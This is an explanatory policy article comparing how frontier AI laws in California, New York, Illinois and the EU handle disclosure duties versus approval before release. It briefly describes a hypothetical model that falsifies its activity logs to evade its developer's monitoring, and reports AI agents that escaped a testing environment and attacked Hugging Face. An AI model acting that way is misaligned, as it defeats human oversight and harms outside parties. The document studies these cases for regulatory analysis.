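# Disclosure duties and approval requirements in frontier AI law

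## Duties to disclose and conditions on release

Frontier AI law is the set of rules governments apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Lawmakers worry mostly about rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York enacted statutes on frontier models in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and found four measures in all of them: a written plan for handling severe risks, an assessment of those risks, steps to reduce them, and publication of the plan.

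A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information but does not make it wait. A gate bars an act, such as training or releasing a model, until something happens that the developer does not control alone. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to involve a long safety document, a date close to the release and a government office interested in the contents.

Two hypothetical laws, the Publication Act and the Permission Act, require a safety report for the same model. Under the Publication Act, the developer must post the report on its website no later than the day of release. Under the Permission Act, it must send the report to an agency and may not release the model until the agency agrees. The reports could be identical, and the testing behind them could cost the same. But if the developer truthfully files everything required and the regulator doesn't respond,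 it may release the model that same day under the Publication Act, while under the Permission Act it must wait for the agency's approval, however long that takes.

A law's default on silence is what it lets a developer do when the developer has filed a complete and truthful report and the regulator has not responded. The test assumes a complete and truthful filing in order to exclude delays that the developer can end alone. The Publication Act also makes a developer hold the model back until its report is finished, but the developer can finish the report without anyone else acting.

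### Models, training and release

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights in a training run, in which a large cluster of computers spends weeks or months passing text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. The developer usually then trains the model further, using fine-tuning, which trains it on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

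Legislators want to regulate only the most powerful models, and they need a measure that a company can apply before its model exists. Most have chosen a threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, while 100,000 such chips running continuously would take twelve days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run has ended.

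Training compute is only a proxy for danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government certification of frontier models, lists among its five main difficulties that a compute threshold may fail to exclude safe models. A threshold can also miss dangerous ones. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition.

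Release means making a model available to outside users, which US statutes call "deploy" and European law calls "place on the market". Under SB 53, a developer that gives its model to another company mainly for development or evaluation has not deployed it. This exception lets a developer send a model to independent testers before release without triggering the duties that come with release.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before release, or without ever releasing it. A company might use a new model to write its software or run its experiments for months without the public knowing about it. A rule that applies only to release does not cover this period, although some of the harms lawmakers have in mind, such as theft of the model's weights or a model evading its developer's oversight, could happen during it.

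Two documents recur in the laws, the safety framework and the transparency report. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk across its models, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when it finds them. A transparency report covers one model, and the developer publishes it when releasing that model. It is roughly a record of how the developer applied its framework to that model.

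### Six types of rule

Laws on AI models, in force or proposed, use six types of rule, including disclosure duties and conditions on release. Each type has a different consequence if the regulator does not respond.

| Type of rule | Example in one line | When may the developer release if the regulator says nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or report | Post a safety report by the day of release. | As soon as the report is online |
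| Keep to your own published plan | Follow the safety framework on your website. | Once it has done what its own plan requires |
| Meet a release standard | Do not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. | Once it judges, at its own legal risk, that the model passes |
| Notify and wait | File 60 days before release; the agency may object in that time. | When the 60 days are over |
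| Obtain prior approval | Do not release without a certificate from the agency. | Not at all |
| Obey a stop power | Withdraw a model if the agency orders it. | At once, since there is no order to obey |

Only notify-and-wait rules and prior approval set conditions on release that a developer cannot remove itself. A law such as SB 53 requires a developer to keep to its published plan, so if the plan promises not to release a model until certain tests are complete, that promise becomes a legal obligation. But the developer can remove the condition by amending the plan. The same would be true of a plan that made release depend on an outside tester's consent, as long as the law let the developer amend it.

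A release standard works like the traffic rule against driving too fast for the conditions. The driver decides what speed is safe, and a court may disagree after a crash. Similarly, the developer doesn't need an official's approval to release a model, but if its lawyers take the prospect of a lawsuit seriously, the standard can delay release for longer than an approval requirement would. A careless agency might approve every application within a day. The silent-regulator test therefore identifies who has to act before a model can be released, not how strict the law is.

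Stop powers are usually combined with other types of rule. The US drug law of 1938 is an early example. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress passed it after a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug, made with an untested toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seize products and required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not refuse the drug within 60 days, it could go on sale, so the scheme was a notify-and-wait rule backed by a stop power. Because statutes combine types in this way, the test gives clearer answers for a single provision than for a whole act.

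Approval can also be required before training. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator must authorise the training run after seeing the planned model, a timetable, an estimate of the model's capabilities and proof of security measures. While training is monitored, the regulator and the firm draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The firm may release the model only after it has run the experiments and the regulator has accepted the results. Approval before training addresses a weakness of approval before release, since a company that has already trained a model can start using it internally without applying for a certificate. *Certified Safe* lists such unsanctioned deployment first among the scheme's practical challenges.

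### How insurers file their prices

US states have applied both approaches to insurance prices for decades. In a "file and use" state, an insurer can charge new rates once it has filed them with the state insurance department. In a "prior approval" state, the department must also approve the rates first. Some states have a third system, "use and file", in which the insurer starts charging the new rates and files them afterwards.

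A single state can combine filing and approval requirements. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, most commercial property and casualty insurance is "file and use", meaning that insurers can file their rates and go ahead without waiting for approval. Workers' compensation, medical malpractice insurance, and any filing that seeks an overall rate increase of 10% or more need prior approval. This focuses the regulator's attention on the filings most likely to cause harm, much as a compute threshold is supposed to do.

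The labels "file-and-use" and "prior approval" can be misleading. According to the notes to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' state-by-state chart, *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), some file-and-use states make insurers wait a set number of days after filing before a rate takes effect, and some prior-approval states treat a filing as approved once a set number of days has passed.

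Before voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, insurers in California did not have to file their rates with the state. The California State Senate's *2023 Proposition 103 Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the new system as prior approval, meaning that the elected insurance commissioner must approve property and casualty rates before an insurer uses them. But the measure also contains what insurance lawyers call a deemer provision, which treats a rate as approved if the commissioner does not act in time. An older description in the Montana Legislature's archive gives the usual deadline as 60 days after public notice of the application, with exceptions. A hearing can extend the wait. Even then, under section 1861.05 of the state's insurance code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, the rate counts as approved after 180 days, or 100 days after the parties submit the case, whichever is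 later, unless the commissioner has disapproved it by then. Continuances can pause the 180 days.

An insurer that has filed truthfully and heard nothing will ordinarily get its rate eventually. California therefore has a notify-and-wait rule under the silent-regulator test, regardless of the fact sheet's label. The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff, because a backlog keeps products off the market under true prior approval, while under a deemer provision they can go on sale unread.

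### Where the ideas come from

Legal scholars call disclosure duties "information-forcing", a term from contract theory whose meaning has since changed. In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, building on earlier work by Charles Goetz and Robert Scott, asked why contract law sometimes fills a gap in an agreement with a term that the parties would not have wanted. Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a miller sued a shipper over the late delivery of a crankshaft that his mill could not run without. The court held that he could not recover his lost profits unless the shipper had known about the special circumstances. Ayres and Gertner called this kind of rule a penalty default. A customer who stands to lose an unusually large amount does badly under the rule if he keeps quiet, so he has a reason to tell the shipper, who can then charge for the risk or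 take more care.

*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applied the idea to regulation. Its model case was California's Proposition 65 of 1986, which requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to a listed carcinogen unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Few polluters could be sure that their warnings had reached everyone or that their risk estimates would survive a lawsuit. A state agency could remove this uncertainty by setting a numerical limit that counted as safe, so companies that would normally resist such limits had a reason to hand over data and help the agency write them. The state set nearly 300 limits. David Roe, who helped write the measure, credited it with an 85% fall in airborne carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally, though other rules and changes in industry practice also affected emissions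 in those years.

An approval requirement can also be information-forcing in this original sense. One of Karkkainen's examples is the US wetlands permit. The law forbids filling a wetland without a permit, and a landowner who wants one must provide evidence that no practicable alternative exists. The ban is the penalty default, which leads the landowner to disclose this information in the application.

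The narrower sense owes much to the Toxics Release Inventory, a programme that the US Congress created in 1986. It required companies to report their releases of listed chemicals each year, but not to reduce them. Reported releases fell, and Karkkainen argued in a 2001 article that public data had let community groups act as informal regulators. People came to see disclosure as a method of regulation in its own right. Brett (2024), in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, accordingly defines information-forcing rules as those under which no further regulatory burden depends on what the disclosure contains. Her definition expressly excludes information that a company files to get a permit, and it matches the disclosure duties in AI law. Brett is also sceptical of the method. She concludes that the inventory had no lasting effect on environmental performance, and that disclosure works better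 where it creates legal burdens that companies want to avoid.

Under the permit power, a legislature forbids an activity and lets an agency allow it case by case. The law professor Richard Epstein attacked this power as a "racket" for administrative abuse. Biber and Ruhl (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, agreed that the power is vast and open to abuse but thought that most of his critique rested on a caricature. In a shorter version of the article, Biber and Ruhl (2016) arranged permits along a line and wrote that the key difference between the two ends is the default. At one end are specific permits, where the activity is "prohibited until permitted" and the agency examines each applicant. At the other are general permits, where the agency allows a whole class of activity in advance and it stays "permitted until prohibited".

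Their scheme also covers a hybrid found in AI proposals, the notice-of-intent system, in which the applicant tells the agency its plans and may go ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. Under the silent-regulator test, a system with no waiting period counts as a disclosure duty with a stop power attached. A developer could then release a model on the day it filed, and the agency would have to respond when the model was already in use.

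Approval regulation is the most demanding of these arrangements. In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether it could suit frontier models. They defined it as licensing that depends at least partly on experiments, including a minimum set that the applicant must carry out, which distinguishes it from licensing based on a fee or a clean record. *Certified Safe* adopts a similar definition, takes aircraft certification as its main model, and recommends that lawmakers consider approval gates in any regime, partly because such gates promote transparency. Ayres and Gertner had argued similarly, in the case of the miller, that people who lose by staying silent tend to disclose what they know.

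## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require before release

California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to write a set of documents, some for the public and some for a state office, and can seek fines from companies that fail to produce them. None of the three states requires official approval before a model is released. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. The other two legislatures copied much of its wording. All three laws also impose one duty beyond disclosure, requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

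### One model's path through SB 53

Suppose a company called Alder, which had revenue of $2 billion last year, starts a training run on 1 March and expects it to pass 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, Alder is a frontier developer from that day, because the definition covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much computing power. Alder is also a "large frontier developer", a class for companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company training the same model would have to publish a shorter transparency report and report serious incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

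SB 53 requires Alder to publish a safety framework on its website, but Alder doesn't have to tell the state that training has begun. The framework must describe Alder's approach to ten subjects, which are listed in the statute's text that AGORA reproduces. They include dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and how Alder reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. No state office receives or approves the framework, so Alder can publish it and start training on the same day.

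By 1 June the model works well enough for Alder's own engineers to use it every day. Alder must now summarize any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use and send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Alder chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

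The statute gives the office little else to do with the internal-use summaries. The office must review developers' incident reports and may forward them, along with whistleblower reports, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither provision mentions the summaries. If a summary alarmed an official, nothing in SB 53 would let the office order Alder to stop using the model. Alder's first summary would be due around 1 September, so if the company releases the model on 20 August, the public will have it before the office has read anything about its internal use.

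Alder must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" making the model available. The report must include basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. As a large developer, Alder must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took to carry out its framework. It can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

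Alder doesn't have to submit this report to a state office either, and could post it at the same moment it releases the model. A substantially modified version of the model needs a new report, and Alder's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

Suppose that on 10 August, ten days before the planned release, an Alder engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. SB 53 counts this as a critical safety incident if the model did it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, Alder must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, by 25 August. The company could lawfully release the model on 20 August and report the incident afterwards, but SB 53 separately prohibits it from giving a materially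 misleading account of the risk in a transparency report published at release.

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Alder would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Even then, SB 53 does not require Alder to withdraw the model or delay its release while the authority responds.

The other kinds of critical safety incident all involve actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The remaining kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office will compile what it learns into an anonymised annual report to the legislature and the governor.

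### The duty to follow one's own framework

The duty to follow a framework comes from the words "comply with", which SB 53 sets beside the duties to write and publish it.

Suppose Alder's framework promises not to release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have spent two weeks trying to break its safeguards. Before SB 53, a company that cut the testing to one week risked mainly embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. Now the early release is itself a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million. A competitor or citizen who notices the broken promise can only complain to the Attorney General's office.

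In Alder's case the law does delay a release, by the two weeks that Alder itself chose. But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to contain such a promise, so a developer can write one that commits it to very little. Alder may also change its framework, and if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let Alder shorten the testing period, release the model and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might well hold Alder to the version on its website at the time of release, but the text doesn't settle the point.

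The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and 0.05% for Alder. The total could be higher because SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a release that breaches three commitments might count as one violation or three. The penalties section provides for monetary penalties but not for an order stopping a release.

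SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance does not cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply has no such exception. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework can therefore avoid liability for saying that it complied and still be liable for failing to comply, although a court could reduce the penalty because the mistake was sincere.

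### Enforcement in California so far

This distinction could have mattered in the first public dispute over the law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that chief executive Sam Altman had described it as the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, to protect against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

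OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, whose results its internal experts had confirmed.

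The Midas Project disputed both the facts and the interpretation. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

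The text of SB 53 gives OpenAI a stronger defense against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of breaking its framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI would have broken it even if the company believed its own interpretation. But the court would first have to choose between two readings of the framework, which OpenAI wrote and could have amended before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

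Nolan also reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. The model was already available when the complaint became public, so the dispute did not delay its release.

A much larger case began in July 2026 and concerned models that OpenAI had not released. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models reached the public internet from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The complaint says that hundreds of agents coordinated for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during training and experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs of the escape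 in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

SB 53 hardly applied to these events. It required no transparency report, because OpenAI had not released the models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who had written it as a state senator, thought this a mistake. The law's definitions partly explain the gap. SB 53 lists a cyberattack by an unsupervised model among the dangers it addresses, but treats it as a catastrophic risk only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage than that would have to qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developer, which excludes behaviour during an evaluation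 designed to elicit it. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

California responded using its general powers of investigation. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that he also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. He announced the lawsuit on 16 November. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

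The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case. On its face, though, California's biggest action against a frontier developer relies on laws that long predate frontier models. The state is asking for an injunction, but no court or official is known to have held up a release under SB 53.

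### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change the text. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole article with text that closely follows SB 53, dropping a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

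Alder could use the same framework and transparency report in California and New York, and publish the report at release in both states. The table shows where the California, New York and Illinois laws differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
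| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Company disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents would change what officials know before a release. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Alder's engineer discovered the falsified logs on 10 August, the report would be due in New York on 13 August, a week before the release, while California might not receive one until 25 August. The New York office could use that week to question the company or alert the state's attorney general,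 but the act does not let it postpone the release.

The new office also has more freedom than its Californian counterpart in handling internal-use summaries, because it may share them with other government bodies. A developer needs the office's agreement to send the summaries less often than every three months, which is a small prior-approval requirement within a disclosure law. If the office doesn't answer, the developer must keep sending summaries every quarter but can continue using the model.

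One New York provision is worded like an approval requirement, although it requires only a filing and a payment. Under the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The wording covers training as well as release. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its principal owners and three contacts, and contains nothing about what a model can do. The office does not approve the statement, so a developer that has filed and paid can proceed without waiting for a response. It does not have to file again for each new model.

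The developer depends on the state for two preliminary steps, because the office has to prescribe the form and the department has to work out each company's share of the costs. If the office never produced a form, a court would be very unlikely to penalise a company for failing to complete it, although a very literal reading of the law could bar anyone from operating a frontier model in New York. The penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of the unpaid share of the costs and any penalty that the attorney general wins.

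### Whether New York's regulator could add a waiting period

A more serious possibility is that an ambitious regulator might try to use the office's broad rulemaking power to turn the duty to publish a report into a duty to publish and then wait. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* contrasts this power with SB 53, which gives no comparable power to the state agency that oversees it. DWT also notes that the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, may seek a leading role on AI similar to the one it has had in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

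The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives some support to both sides. The office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples include reporting information about an incident after it has happened and sending safety frameworks to the office. The list is not exhaustive, and "safety" is a broad purpose. But all the examples concern information, and the legislature said it intended to create more transparency. A rule that made developers wait 30 days between publishing a transparency report and releasing a model would also contradict the act, which allows them to do both at the same time.

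A regulator could try to impose a waiting period less directly, by creating a new report that developers must file 14 days before each planned release. It might call this a reporting requirement, but in practice developers would have to notify the regulator and then wait to release.

New York's courts would probably be sceptical of a required pause before every release. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A required pause looks like such a choice, particularly as the legislature had just removed the act's only ban on releasing dangerous models. The office can very likely demand more information, and perhaps demand it sooner. Beyond that, it could hope to defend little more than a short notice period attached to a new filing. Requiring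 developers to obtain its consent would need a new statute.

### The Illinois audit

To enforce a safety framework, an attorney general has to find out what happened inside the company, and California relies partly on employees for this. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Illinois protects employees and also requires an outside audit.

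Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the only one of the three states to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers do not have to have and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. The annual audit duty begins on that same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

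The enrolled bill, the final text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, sets no separate start date for the duty to publish a transparency report, so the duty appears to apply from January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but Illinois will not require it to have a framework until a year later. This gap should make little practical difference to a company that already has a framework under California law. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which California and New York do not.

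The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and reporting, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general.

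None of this has to happen before a release. If Alder completes an audit in March 2028 and releases a model in April, the next auditor may not examine that release until 2029. The auditor reports on compliance and has no power to approve a model or keep it off the market. If the report shows that the developer broke a promise, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A developer that skips the audit is also liable for a penalty.

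Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting.

An audit would have been useful in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders had to infer from published documents whether OpenAI had put the disputed safeguards in place and how well its proxy tests measured autonomy. An auditor with access to internal records could have reported on both, and the public would have seen at least a redacted version of the findings. The auditor could also have given an opinion on what the framework's ambiguous sentence required, but OpenAI could have disagreed until a court decided. The model would have been in use for months by then.

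## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require before release

If Alder also wants to sell its model in the European Union, it has to notify a regulator within weeks of starting to train the model. Alder still doesn't need permission to release the model, but the regulator can later demand that the company withdraw it. These rules come partly from the AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and partly from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

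### A binding act and a voluntary code

The AI Act's duties for developers, or "providers", of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

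Article 55 gives little guidance on how to meet its requirements, so the code of practice supplies the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to 10 July 2025 and describes it as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

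A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act and show this another way. Signing doesn't guarantee immunity, because under the code adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission promised signatories "increased trust" and said it would focus on checking whether they follow the code. Breaching the code is not itself a ground for a fine, but it would probably be good evidence that a signatory had breached Article 55.

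### From the training run to the release

The EU threshold is lower than the American ones and does not depend on revenue. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Alder expects to pass it when training starts on 1 March, so its notification is due by 15 March. If Alder already knew in February, when it booked the computing time, that the model would meet the threshold, the two weeks began then.

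Alder may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. Alder's duties depend on the outcome. Alder can continue training in the meantime, and Article 52 doesn't require it to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing the model.

The code then requires a safety framework and sets more demanding requirements for its content than SB 53 does. Alder must divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Finally, it must explain whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to proceed, though it could truthfully write that such input has no effect.

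Signatories must confirm the framework, meaning approve it under their own governance procedures, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

The two-week rule is the closest thing in the code to a waiting period. A company that confirmed its first framework on 10 August could not put its model on the market until 24 August, even if the AI Office had no comments. But the two weeks run from an internal decision, not from a filing, and the code gives the office no right to object during that time. The rule also has little effect on a company that already has a framework, since updates do not start a new two-week period.

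During training, Alder runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation. Before release, it must carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, tests the model for relevant capabilities and tendencies, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Alder must involve independent evaluators or explain why it qualifies for an exception.

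Signatories report the results in the Model Report, a confidential document for the AI Office. They must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the office can judge the results for itself. The AI Office receives far more than California's public does from a transparency report. The EU public may receive less than California's, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

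Measure 7.7 of the code requires signatories to provide access to the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market". The table shows how the deadlines apply to Alder, which still plans to release its model on 20 August.

| Step | Deadline | Alder's latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations | 15 March |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release | 12 April |
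| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirmation | About 19 April |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before release | 20 August |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 20 August |
| Give it the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days late | About 10 September |

The last row comes from a provision that lets a signatory delay the Model Report "by up to 15 business days" if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for proceeding and any news that changes the wider risk picture, such as a more efficient training technique. The detailed test results and the description of safeguards can follow up to three weeks after release. The stated purpose is "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", which would be hard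 to reconcile with a requirement to wait for the office's consent.

The good-faith condition gives the AI Office some control over the paperwork but not over the release. The code doesn't require signatories to obtain a finding of good faith in advance. If the office objected, Alder could finish the full report and release the model as planned.

The code also does not require the AI Office to acknowledge, read or approve a Model Report before release. The office would struggle to do so quickly, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Alder later upgrades the model, it must complete an updated report before putting the upgrade on the market, but it has five business days after confirming the update to give the office access, so customers could already be using the new version by then.

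### The self-judged stop

The code requires more than disclosure. Under a pure disclosure duty, a company could truthfully report that its model is too dangerous to release and then release it anyway. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The commitment covers development and use as well as release, so in principle it could stop Alder's engineers from using the model in June.

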